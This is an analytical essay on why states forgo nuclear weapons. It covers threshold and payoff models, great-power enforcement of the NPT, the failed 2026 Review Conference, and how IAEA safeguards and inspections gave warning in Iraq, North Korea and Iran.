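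### Ten states and one small change

When states' decisions to build nuclear weapons depend on how many others have already built them, it is hard to predict the outcome from their average willingness to build. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point about riots in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), and the economist Thomas Schelling studied similar chain reactions in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978).

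In a hypothetical group of ten states, numbered from 0 to 9, each state has a threshold, the number of other states that must have the bomb before it will build one too. Each state's threshold is the same as its number. State 0 builds a bomb regardless of what the others do. That meets State 1's threshold, so it builds one too. There are now two nuclear powers, which is enough for State 2, and so on until all ten have the bomb.

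If State 1's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, State 0 still builds, but States 1 and 2 each wait for two others to build first, and the remaining states wait for more. No other state builds, so the region has one nuclear power instead of ten, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An observer might describe the first region as full of militarists and the second as peaceful apart from one rogue government, even though nine of the ten governments are identical in the two cases.

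| Change to the original thresholds | States that end up with the bomb |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| State 1 waits for two others | 1 |
| State 5 waits for six others | 5 |
| State 1 waits for two others, but State 9 builds for reasons of its own | 10 |

A guarantee or threat that makes one government slightly more reluctant to acquire nuclear weapons can therefore keep many others from acquiring them, if it reaches a state early in the chain. The same change to State 5 would come too late to stop five of the ten.

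The last row of the table shows what happens if State 9 builds because of a coup or a local war. There are then two nuclear powers, so States 1 and 2 build, which makes four, and the remaining states follow until all ten have weapons. A region with one nuclear state may therefore be a single such event away from having ten. A long record of restraint does not by itself show that restraint is robust, because a region that had merely been lucky would have the same record.

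In this example, any state's bomb counts towards the others' thresholds, whereas in the neighbour argument only a rival's bomb matters. If the ten states formed five separate pairs of rivals, one state determined to build a bomb would provoke only its rival, and the process would stop at two nuclear states. A long chain requires states that belong to more than one rivalry, as India does with China and Pakistan. The neighbour argument therefore gives less reason than the threshold model to fear a worldwide cascade, but good reason to worry about particular borders.

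### Why great powers might pay

Even if free-riding weakens enforcement, a state that benefits enough from enforcement will act alone. In the sanctions example, a great power that valued success at 8 would spend the 6 itself, even if it cared nothing for the other nine states, which would benefit for free. The historian Francis Gavin, whom Maddux quotes in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews of research on nuclear history, says that the United States restrained other countries' nuclear programmes in its own interest. In his view, public goods and global security were at most "welcome by-products".

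In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the NPT relies on both willing compliance and coercion. Their theory combines two scholarly views of the treaty, as a grand bargain that most countries wanted and as a cartel through which the nuclear powers kept everyone else out. In their account, most states comply willingly because they prefer general restraint to a world full of nuclear powers. A few would build nuclear weapons anyway, and only coercion stops them. The superpowers could enforce the treaty only because so few states needed coercing.

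Suppose the superpowers value general restraint at 50 and the burden of coercing each spoiler at 10. They will police up to five spoilers. If there are eight, the total burden of 80 exceeds the benefit, so the superpowers stop policing, and states that had been willing to abstain begin to worry about neighbours whom nobody is restraining.

The superpowers also faced a collective-action problem between themselves. Julia Macdonald explains in Maddux's forum that they colluded to share the costs and avoid exploitation, since each would have gained by arming its own allies while the other restrained its allies. Coe and Vaynman think that trouble with newly nuclear allies, France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union, persuaded both superpowers to cooperate. They support the theory with the record of the treaty negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed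 to join or comply.

Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in the forum, doubts their account of the motive. He thinks that Moscow was worried about West Germany all along, and that the growing Soviet arsenal exposed the United States to attack and so forced Washington to seek stability. His objection concerns why the collusion began, and the theory could hold even if he is right. The neighbour argument depends instead on whether the policing reassured anyone.

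Coe and Vaynman keep more of the neighbour argument than one might expect. Hal Brands, in the same forum, stresses the expectation that great powers will stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, so that a state which abstains does not fall behind its peers. This preserves the assurance premise, since a government still holds back because it expects its rivals to do so, but its confidence comes from Washington and Moscow as much as from the inspectors in Vienna. The joint-loss premise also survives for most states, if not all. Coe and Vaynman's account does drop the suggestion that non-nuclear states solved the problem among themselves with the help of a treaty.

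### A price for each state

Daniel Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a contract in which a cartel of nuclear powers offers all other states benefits in exchange for restraint. He models these states as pairs of local rivals, with each pair in a prisoner's dilemma.

Let z measure how intense a rivalry is, and let c be the cost of building the bomb. If neither rival arms, both get 0. If both arm, each gets −c, since the weapons cancel out and only the bill remains. A state that arms alone gets z − c, and its unarmed rival gets −z. The cartel offers a reward a for joining and complying, and threatens a sanction d for refusing. A state accepts if

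a + d ≥ z − c.

The reward and the threatened sanction together must be worth at least what the state would gain by arming. Verdier assumes that everybody knows z and c, so no state has secret intentions, but inspectors in his model may fail to notice a state that joins and then cheats.

Suppose three states each belong to a different rivalry, and each state's restraint is worth 6 to the cartel. The bomb would cost any of them 3, and their values of z are 4, 7 and 12. Ignoring threats, the cartel would therefore have to pay them 1, 4 and 9 to abstain. The third state's price is more than its restraint is worth. To get the other two with a uniform treaty, the cartel would have to offer both of them 4, for a total of 8. It would spend less if the treaty offered every state 1 and a private deal gave the second state another 3. Even if that deal cost 1 to negotiate, the total would be 6. Separate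 deals with every state would avoid overpaying, but they would require well over a hundred negotiations.

The result is a uniform treaty for the states that are easy to satisfy, bilateral deals for those in the middle, and exclusion for the rest, with sanctions to make staying outside less attractive. Verdier finds all three in the historical record. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly and would probably have settled for less than the treaty gave them. South Korea needed more persuasion. When it planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, while Brazil, Argentina and several others waited decades to join.

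In this model, neighbours determine how much a state gives up by abstaining, but they are no longer the reason it abstains. If B is unarmed, building moves A from 0 to z − c. If B is armed, building moves A from −z to −c. A gains z − c in both cases, so the condition "if, and only if, its neighbors remain non-nuclear" no longer applies. A state abstains because somebody has paid it to, regardless of what it believes about its rival's intentions.

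That is a consequence of the payoffs Verdier chose, and one of his own examples fits it badly. He reports that in 1963 Tage Erlander, Sweden's prime minister, told the United States that his country could build nuclear weapons quickly and had no wish to, but that the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Erlander hoped that an agreement among the great powers would spare his government the choice. He may have been exaggerating to make the Americans keep the bomb from the Germans. But if he meant what he said, what Sweden would require in return for restraint depended on what another state did, as in an assurance game. Egypt is another case where the two accounts overlap. The American diplomacy that Verdier credits with keeping Egypt from the bomb produced a bilateral deal, but it included reassurances that Israel would not "introduce" nuclear weapons into the region.

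The membership record can't easily separate the two accounts. In Verdier's model, rivals share the same z, and if they also face the same costs, the cartel will either buy both states' compliance or give up on both. The neighbour argument also predicts that rivals will move together. Both accounts therefore fit the cases of India and Pakistan, which are both outside the treaty, and Argentina and Brazil, which both joined late. Separating them would require evidence on whether a state changed its position when its rival's behaviour changed but the great powers' offers did not.

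If great powers do supply the enforcement, it lasts only as long as they have an interest in it. *Durable institution under fire?*, an article on the treaty's prospects in a world with several competing powers, points out that cooperation gets harder as the number of states whose consent matters grows, and that China and Russia have less reason to maintain arrangements that Washington prefers. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, already consider American non-proliferation policy less effective than it was. Weaker enforcement also endangers states with no interest in great-power politics. If Brands is right about the expectation that keeps them from building nuclear weapons, they have to ask who else will restrain their rivals.

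### Why should five states be exempt?

The neighbour argument shows why non-nuclear states would want each other bound by a treaty, but not why that treaty should exempt the five nuclear-weapon states. A state worried only about its neighbours could be equally content with a treaty that bound everyone.

The premises even seem to count against exempting the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which include some of the world's bitterest rivals. If, as the joint-loss premise holds, rivals are all worse off when they all have nuclear weapons, one would expect Washington, Moscow and Beijing to prefer joint disarmament. They may prefer it but be unable to verify it. Or they may believe that nuclear deterrence has kept the peace between them, in which case they need to explain why it would not do the same for Iran and Saudi Arabia.

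Defenders of the treaty usually reply that this criticism compares it with general disarmament, which was not on offer in 1968. A non-nuclear state had to choose between a world with five nuclear powers and one in which its neighbours had nuclear weapons too, and it was safer in the first. Nye's defence of inequality is similar. This argument explains well why governments signed, but it is weaker as a justification, because an unfair agreement can still leave a party better off than having none, as when a tenant accepts an unfair rent to avoid sleeping in the street.

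Another reply is that somebody has to enforce the rules, and the five are the ones who can. All five are permanent members of the UN Security Council, which handles cases of non-compliance. But much of this enforcement requires no nuclear weapons. The United States stopped South Korea's plutonium plant with reactor fuel and a promise about troops. Nuclear guarantees to allies are the exception, since they require a nuclear arsenal. Verdier contrasts Norway, which ruled out its own bomb once it was in NATO, with neighbouring Sweden, which had no such guarantee and kept its programme until 1972. The need for guarantees supports an exemption for the United States, and perhaps once for the Soviet Union, better than one for all five.

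Defenders can also say that established nuclear powers have secure forces and long practice in avoiding accidents, while a new one would go through a dangerous early period. That may well be true, but it is unrelated to the treaty's cut-off date, and India could now say much the same about itself.

### Whether disarmament by the five affects anyone else

Many diplomats reject Sagan's inference that disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states hardly matters to non-nuclear states. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's most senior disarmament official, called non-proliferation and disarmament "two sides of the same coin" at the close of the 2026 Review Conference. According to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), she told the five that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their obligations if the five neglected theirs.

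The historical evidence for her warning is mixed. The superpowers enlarged their arsenals for most of the treaty's first two decades, yet new members kept joining. The superpowers then made very deep cuts. During those years South Africa and three former Soviet republics gave up the nuclear weapons on their soil, but India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons and North Korea left the treaty. The end of the Cold War changed so much else at the same time that these successes and failures are weak evidence about the effect of disarmament.

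In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012), Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who contributed to Fields's volume, reviewed the "linkage argument" that progress on disarmament helps non-proliferation. He thought it probably would help, but only modestly, as one influence among many. Disarmament could also encourage proliferation, because an ally that relies on American warheads may reconsider building its own if those warheads disappear.

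The link looks more plausible for support of wider non-proliferation efforts than for the decision to forgo a bomb. A government may have no intention of building one and still decide not to accept more intrusive inspections, join in sanctions or vote against a friend. James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School makes this distinction in his comment on Fields's volume, saying that a state can forgo an arsenal and remain a "no show" when other non-proliferation efforts need support. Resentment of the five could easily reduce these contributions, which are also the most exposed to free-riding. A government that would rather not contribute anyway has a respectable excuse in saying that the five have not kept their side of the bargain. This makes the effect hard to measure, since a government that had never meant to contribute would offer the same excuse.

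### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document. The eleventh conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one, like those of 2015 and 2022. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three conferences in a row had never failed before.

The conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, saw there was no consensus and did not put his draft forward. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. In 2022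 the obstacle had been Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and in 2015 it had been a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) notes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. If the neighbour argument is right, this advice would be hard to follow, because regional fears are the reason most members joined.

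States also quarrelled over disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their disagreements, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. According to the United Nations, the passages removed by the final draft included language on no first use of nuclear weapons and on a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February 2026. A paragraph on North Korea's weapons was also removed, apparently because Russia objected, to the annoyance of Japan and South Korea. The members of what Coe and Vaynman call a cartel could still protect their privileges, but they could no longer agree to criticise a state that had left the treaty and built the bomb, which is the part of the cartel's work that benefits other countries.

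The failure to agree on a document is weak evidence about how much support the treaty has. Agreement by consensus is a weakest-link good, because any one government can block it. Even if each of the 130 states that sent diplomats had been 99 per cent likely to accept a text, independently of the others, the chance of unanimity would have been only about 27 per cent.

Earlier failures did not lead to a rush to acquire nuclear weapons either. After the first conference in 1975, which produced only a weak declaration, the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal thought that many nations were giving up hope of stopping proliferation. The conferences of 1980 and 1990 both ended without agreement, yet South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, and France and China joined in 1992. But in the early 1990s Washington and Moscow were on better terms than they had been for decades, and their cooperation could make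 up for a bad conference. There was no such cooperation in 2026.

The conference's failure changed nobody's legal obligations, as Nakamitsu pointed out, and inspectors could continue their work without a final document. A government that wants to know whether its neighbour is building a bomb will learn much more from inspectors than from conference speeches. The neighbour's abstention is therefore probably the good that the failure harms least. In BASIC's commentary *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), Alexis Cudey argues that the damage is to the treaty's political legitimacy and the mutual confidence behind it. Lost legitimacy would weaken the norm and give governments another reason to leave inspection and enforcement to others.

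Lost confidence could be more serious, because every government sees a public failure at once and knows that the others have seen it. In the example with nine rivals, a government that thinks each rival is 96 per cent likely to hold back estimates a 69 per cent chance that all nine will, and it shows restraint. If its estimate for each rival falls to 95 per cent, it builds nuclear weapons. Nobody has shown that the conference changed any government's estimate by even one point, and the parties will not hold another until 2031.

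## How safeguards give rivals confidence and warning

A state that holds back because its rival does must know what happens inside the rival's nuclear plants. Rivals seldom open their plants to each other, although Argentina and Brazil eventually did, so the NPT assigns inspections to the IAEA. In October 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, at over 1,400 facilities. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* adds that the agency had drawn conclusions about 179 states.

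### From a declaration to the Security Council

A non-nuclear-weapon state that signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA declares all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Under the original rules, it could wait until 180 days before material arrived at a new plant to submit the design. A later rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the design as soon as the government decides to build, which can give other states years of extra notice. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran stopped applying the newer rule in February 2021. It is the only state with significant nuclear activities under such an agreement that does not apply the rule.

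The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure only 512 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is enough for a bomb. The missing plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, or it may never have existed, since every measurement contains some error. The problem is worse at large plants, where an error of 1 per cent on 8,000 kg a year comes to 80 kg.

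Inspectors cannot measure everything on every visit, so they put seals on containers and cameras in storerooms. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened the container since the last visit. If the cameras stop, the inspectors lose what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge and have to measure the material again. During an inspection they compare the records with the stock, weigh and test items chosen at random, and send samples to a laboratory.

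When a state's figures do not add up, or it refuses access, the director general reports to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Years may pass between these steps. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that reporting the case to the Security Council required another resolution, which the Board passed on 9 September 2026.

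### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA bases its targets on how much material a state would need for one bomb and how quickly the state could use it. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. The timeliness goal is the longest time inspectors aim to allow between a diversion and its detection. The IAEA bases this goal on the conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

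| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month | 7–10 days if already metal, 1–3 weeks if not |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month | 7–10 days if already metal, 1–3 weeks if not |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year | 3–12 months |

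These goals concern warning time because unarmed inspectors cannot stop a government from taking its own plutonium. They can only alert others, preferably before the government builds a bomb. Low-enriched uranium needs only an annual check because a state would have to enrich it further to use it in a bomb. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium are checked monthly, which is longer than the estimated conversion time behind the goal. A state could have the metal parts ready in under three weeks, before the next check. A bomb can also require less than a significant quantity, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

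### Deterring a cheat and informing a neighbour

Kaplow argues in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* that inspections reduce cheating in two ways. They make violations more likely to be discovered and punished, so fewer states cheat. Other states know this and expect fewer violations, which makes them less likely to cheat themselves. This reassurance matters only when one state's compliance depends on whether others comply. Kaplow contrasts arms control with some human rights treaties, since a government does not usually start mistreating its citizens because a foreign government has done so.

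The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement mentions deterring the diversion of nuclear material "by the risk of early detection", but not reassuring neighbours. The case for safeguards among regional rivals depends on both. A government that never wanted a bomb does not need to be deterred, but it is still safer if its neighbours can see that it has none.

Inspectors with a limited budget can deter cheating partly by being unpredictable. In a research memo in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar*, Rebecca Ward describes a game between inspectors and a state with two plants, one that enriches uranium and one that separates plutonium from spent fuel. The state knows which checks the inspectors could make, but not which ones they will choose. Ward wrote a computer program that finds the best strategy for each side at a given budget, although she had to invent the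 costs.

Suppose inspectors can visit only one of the two plants. A visit catches cheating 90 per cent of the time at the enrichment plant and 60 per cent of the time at the other. If they always went to the same plant, the state could cheat at the other without risk. Their best plan is to choose at random, going to the enrichment plant 40 per cent of the time and to the other plant, where cheating is harder to spot, 60 per cent of the time. The chance of detection is then 36 per cent wherever the state cheats (0.4 × 0.9, or 0.6 × 0.6).

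At that detection rate, cheating is unattractive only if the penalty for being caught is at least 1.8 times the gain from succeeding. At a detection rate of 70 per cent, a penalty of 0.43 times the gain would be enough. Severe punishment can therefore deter cheating even when inspection is weak. Reassuring a rival is harder, because the rival wants to know whether the state has in fact been deterred.

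### What a clean report is worth

Suppose A gives its rival B a 60 per cent chance of being restrained. In the first assurance game, A's trust threshold was two-thirds, so without further information it would build. Inspectors then visit B and report finding nothing. Assume they catch secret programmes 70 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm.

Of 100 rivals like B, 60 would be restrained, and all of them would get clean reports. Inspectors would catch 28 of the 40 that were building and miss the other 12, so 60 of the 72 clean reports would be true. A clean report therefore raises A's confidence that B is restrained from 60 per cent to 83 per cent (60 ÷ 72), and A now holds back.

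If the inspectors catch only 20 per cent of secret programmes, they find 8 of the 40 and miss 32. Of the 92 rivals with clean reports, 60 are restrained, so A's confidence rises only to 65 per cent. That is just short of the threshold, and A builds. A clean report may use the same words whatever the detection rate. To raise A's confidence from 60 per cent to two-thirds, inspectors have to catch at least a quarter of secret programmes, and A has to know that they do.

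The better system still leaves A exposed to the builders it misses. A would have built against all 100 rivals without inspectors, but now it builds against only the 28 that were caught and trusts the other 72, of which 12 are building. If the inspectors also raised false alarms about one restrained rival in ten, A would arm against 34 rivals, 6 of which were not building.

Time may not make up for a weak system's low catch rate, because the inspectors' chance of success in one year usually depends on what they missed the year before. If each year's chance were independent, two clean reports in a row at a 20 per cent catch rate would raise A's confidence to 70 per cent. But if B has hidden its programme in a building that inspectors have no right to enter, they will miss it every year, and ten clean reports should give A no more confidence than one.

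A's confidence before the report also matters. If A starts at 30 per cent, a clean report from even the better system raises its confidence only to 59 per cent, and it builds anyway. If A starts at 70 per cent, it holds back even without a report. In research described in the Stanton Foundation memos, Jane Vaynman similarly argues that states which feel sure about a rival's incentives to cheat tend to sign treaties with little or no enforcement, while those that are unsure sometimes accept more monitoring.

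A clean report increases A's trust in B, while early warning reduces the trust A needs. In the repeated game, which used different payoffs from those here, a state needed 91 per cent confidence in a rival with a three-year head start, but only 39 per cent if the head start was two years. Confidence of 83 per cent would be too low in the first case, while 60 per cent would be more than enough in the second. With those numbers, an extra year of warning does more for restraint than the better detection rate.

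### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. They found the declared material where it should have been. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers to search the country, and inspectors uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings near those they had been inspecting. After invading Kuwait in 1990, the Iraqi government had also started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from inspected reactor fuel.

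The inspectors had mostly done what governments asked, which was to check declared material at declared sites. Their agreement covered all of Iraq's nuclear material and allowed special inspections elsewhere, but they had little information about where to look, so their chance of finding a secret site was close to zero. Iraq's clean reports therefore gave its neighbours almost no information about such sites, and any neighbour that did not understand this was reassured without good reason.

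When inspectors uncover a violation, other governments learn that one state cheated and may also conclude that the treaty cannot restrain cheaters. Kaplow therefore calls information about a treaty's record a double-edged sword. The discovery in Iraq could have made the NPT's remaining members less confident in each other, even though nothing about those members had changed.

In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further, voluntary agreement. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, which spin fast to enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit many more places, generally at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if already on site. They may also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away completely.

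For a state without the Additional Protocol, the most the IAEA can conclude each year is that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the protocol is in force and inspectors have answered their remaining questions, the agency can conclude this about *all* nuclear material. More than 140 states now have the protocol in force, but several dozen do not, and Argentina and Brazil long refused to sign it. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 and applied it for a time, but never ratified it and stopped applying it in February 2021. The IAEA has reported that, without the protocol, it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

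A government may limit inspections for reasons other than hiding a bomb. In the Stanton Foundation memos, Andrew Coe asks why the United States did not cover Iraq with inspectors in the 1990s, as it could in principle have done. One obstacle he examines is that closer inspection may endanger the regime being inspected. Some leaders also want their enemies to be unsure what weapons they have. Benson and Wen call this "deterrence by doubt," a phrase an Iraqi general used to describe Saddam Hussein's policy. In their model, such ambiguity can spare a state the cost of a bomb, but only under limited conditions, and otherwise it leads to arming or war.

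### States with hardly any inspection

Many states have so little nuclear material that regular inspections would waste the IAEA's budget. Since the 1970s, these states have been able to sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual procedures. Under the older version, a state did not have to send an initial inventory, and inspectors did not make routine visits. The state could hold up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, an amount the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

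The small quantities protocol makes sense for a small island with a hospital and no reactor, but less so for a state with money, rivals and nuclear plans, because inspectors must then rely largely on the government's word. The IAEA Board tightened the protocol in 2005. The new version excludes states with an existing or planned nuclear plant, requires the others to send an inventory, and allows inspections. Roughly a hundred states have one version or the other, but the IAEA could not impose the new text on those that had signed the old one. Saudi Arabia, one of Iran's main rivals, still had the old version while it was building its first research reactor, and asked to give it up only in 2024.

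### A bomb programme that breaks no rule until the end

Even perfect inspections would not solve the problem of enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 138 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. Enriching it to 5 per cent uranium-235, a normal level for power reactors, reduces that ratio to 19 to one, and enriching it to 60 per cent reduces it to less than one to one. Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium, which is about 90 per cent uranium-235, is therefore done by the time the uranium is suitable for power reactors, and nearly all of it is done by 60 per cent.

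The NPT sets no upper limit on enrichment. A state can stockpile enriched uranium under seals and cameras, pass every inspection, and then give three months' notice of withdrawal under Article X, or expel the inspectors and start work on a weapon the same day. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty to have produced uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA estimated that it had 440.9 kg by June 2025. A significant quantity at that level is about 42 kg, so this was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

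A rival may know exactly what its neighbour has and still be afraid, because inspectors can report that no material is missing but cannot promise that it will still be there next month. Limits on the stock would help by lengthening breakout time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lengthened it by capping enrichment at 3.67 per cent, but the NPT contains no such cap.

### Thirteen years of warning about North Korea

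North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. The treaty gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but it took more than six years. When inspectors arrived in 1992, the government said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Laboratory tests suggested it had done so several times. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites where it suspected waste from the separation was stored.

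North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, and agreed with the United States the following year to freeze its plutonium programme. That agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

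Safeguards worked much better in North Korea than in Iraq. Inspectors found evidence of a false declaration within months of their first visits, more than 13 years before the country's first nuclear test. The IAEA Board reported the case to the Security Council in 1993 and again in 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. Other governments knew early that North Korea was probably cheating, but this did not stop it from getting the bomb.

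### What use is a warning that nobody acts on?

The Council did act after the Board reported Iran in 2006. It ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when Iran did not. In September 2026 the Board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association considers action by the Council unlikely because both can veto it (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). When the Council met in October, Russia and China opposed even putting the subject on the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak.

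A defender of the neighbour argument can reply that it does not depend on the UN Security Council. Even if the Council does nothing, a warned rival can use the time to build its own bomb, which shortens the cheating state's head start.

The reply is sound only for a state that can build a bomb in the time available. Three months' notice is of little use to a country with no enrichment plant, and even several years may be too short. Such a country could prepare by acquiring a plant in advance, as Article IV allows, but its neighbour would then have less warning and the same reason to prepare. If both do so, inspectors may find no violation even as each state becomes less sure that it could respond in time.

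A rival can also use the time to attack. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The finding did not necessarily cause the attack, since a campaign of that size takes much longer than a day to plan. Benson and Wen show why fear of attack endangers restraint. In one outcome of their model without inspections, the stronger state attacks. Its opponent expected this and armed, even if it had no other reason to want nuclear weapons, because it would rather fight with them than without.

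### Iran since the inspectors left

Before the war, Iran was among the most closely inspected countries in the world. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports hundreds of inspections a year, or more than 1,000 days of work by one person. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors for their safety at the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

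Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. Since the February attacks, inspectors have reached only the Bushehr power plant, in June and again in September. Thirteen of the facilities, including several research reactors and laboratories in Tehran, were not damaged in the 2025 attacks, so bomb damage cannot explain all of the missed inspections. The IAEA does not know the precise location of one declared enrichment plant, which inspectors had been due to examine in June 2025, when the war began.

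The uranium enriched to 60 per cent matters most, and inspectors have been unable to check it for more than 17 months. The IAEA's timeliness goal for detecting diversion of such material is one month. Some of the stock may have been destroyed, but The Straits Times reports that the IAEA believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. Satellite photographs showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because in February 2021 it lost access to the workshops that make them. Iran's neighbours therefore lack both of the main figures for estimating how long it would need to build a bomb.

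On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted. It suggested "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's president had said in September that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, took a harder line on 29 November, objecting that the IAEA was demanding access while refusing to condemn attacks on sites it had been supervising (Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

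An inability to rule out a diversion does not prove that one occurred, and Iran denies that it wants a bomb. How much Iran's refusal to admit inspectors should worry a neighbour depends on why Iran might refuse. If the neighbour had put the chance that Iran was restrained at 60 per cent, and governments building a bomb are twice as likely to keep inspectors out as other governments, the refusal lowers that chance to 43 per cent. If any government would keep inspectors out after being bombed, it stays at 60. Because Iran was bombed, its refusal is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than North Korea's was in 1993, especially at the damaged sites. The refusal is harder to excuse at the undamaged ones. But in the earlier example, 60 per cent was too low for the neighbour to choose restraint without a clean inspection report.

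## Whether states made their restraint depend on others

The neighbour argument is about why governments hold back, so one way to test it is to ask them. The United Nations did this in 1962, six years before the NPT opened for signature. In resolution 1664 (XVI), the General Assembly told U Thant, the Acting Secretary-General, to find out on what conditions countries without nuclear weapons might promise not to make them, acquire them or host another country's. The resolution's text is in the United Nations' *Addendum 1 to the Report of the Acting Secretary-General on the Inquiry* (1962). Sweden and seven other states sponsored the resolution, and a British MP's question in Hansard (1962) gave the vote as 58 to 10, with four NATO members in favour.

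Kaplow, citing the non-proliferation analyst Henry Sokolski, writes that 62 nations answered the inquiry and that most would give up the right to the bomb only if their neighbours did. The replies themselves support the neighbour argument much less than this account suggests. The United Nations' *Addendum 2 to the Report of the Acting Secretary-General on the Inquiry* (1962) collects 44 of them, four from nuclear powers. Of the other 40 governments, eight at most tied a promise to what their neighbours or region did. Another 18 replies may have arrived later, but even if all of them had named the neighbours, the total would be 26 out of 62, less than half.

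The claim would be more accurate with "other states" in place of "neighbours". About fifteen of the 40 wanted similar promises from other countries, near or far.

### What governments asked for

Chile came closest to Sagan's wording. It would renounce nuclear weapons provided that the other Latin American countries gave an equivalent undertaking.

Poland's only preliminary condition was reciprocity, particularly between states "whose mutual attitude is essential for their security", and it had West Germany in mind. Since 1957 Poland had been promoting the Rapacki plan, named after its foreign minister, for a zone without nuclear weapons in Poland, Czechoslovakia and the two German states. East Germany and Czechoslovakia had already agreed, so only West Germany's consent was missing. Czechoslovakia was ready to make the promise if all non-nuclear states made it and kept it. It added that an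 agreement in Europe would have to cover countries outside the United Nations, and named West Germany.

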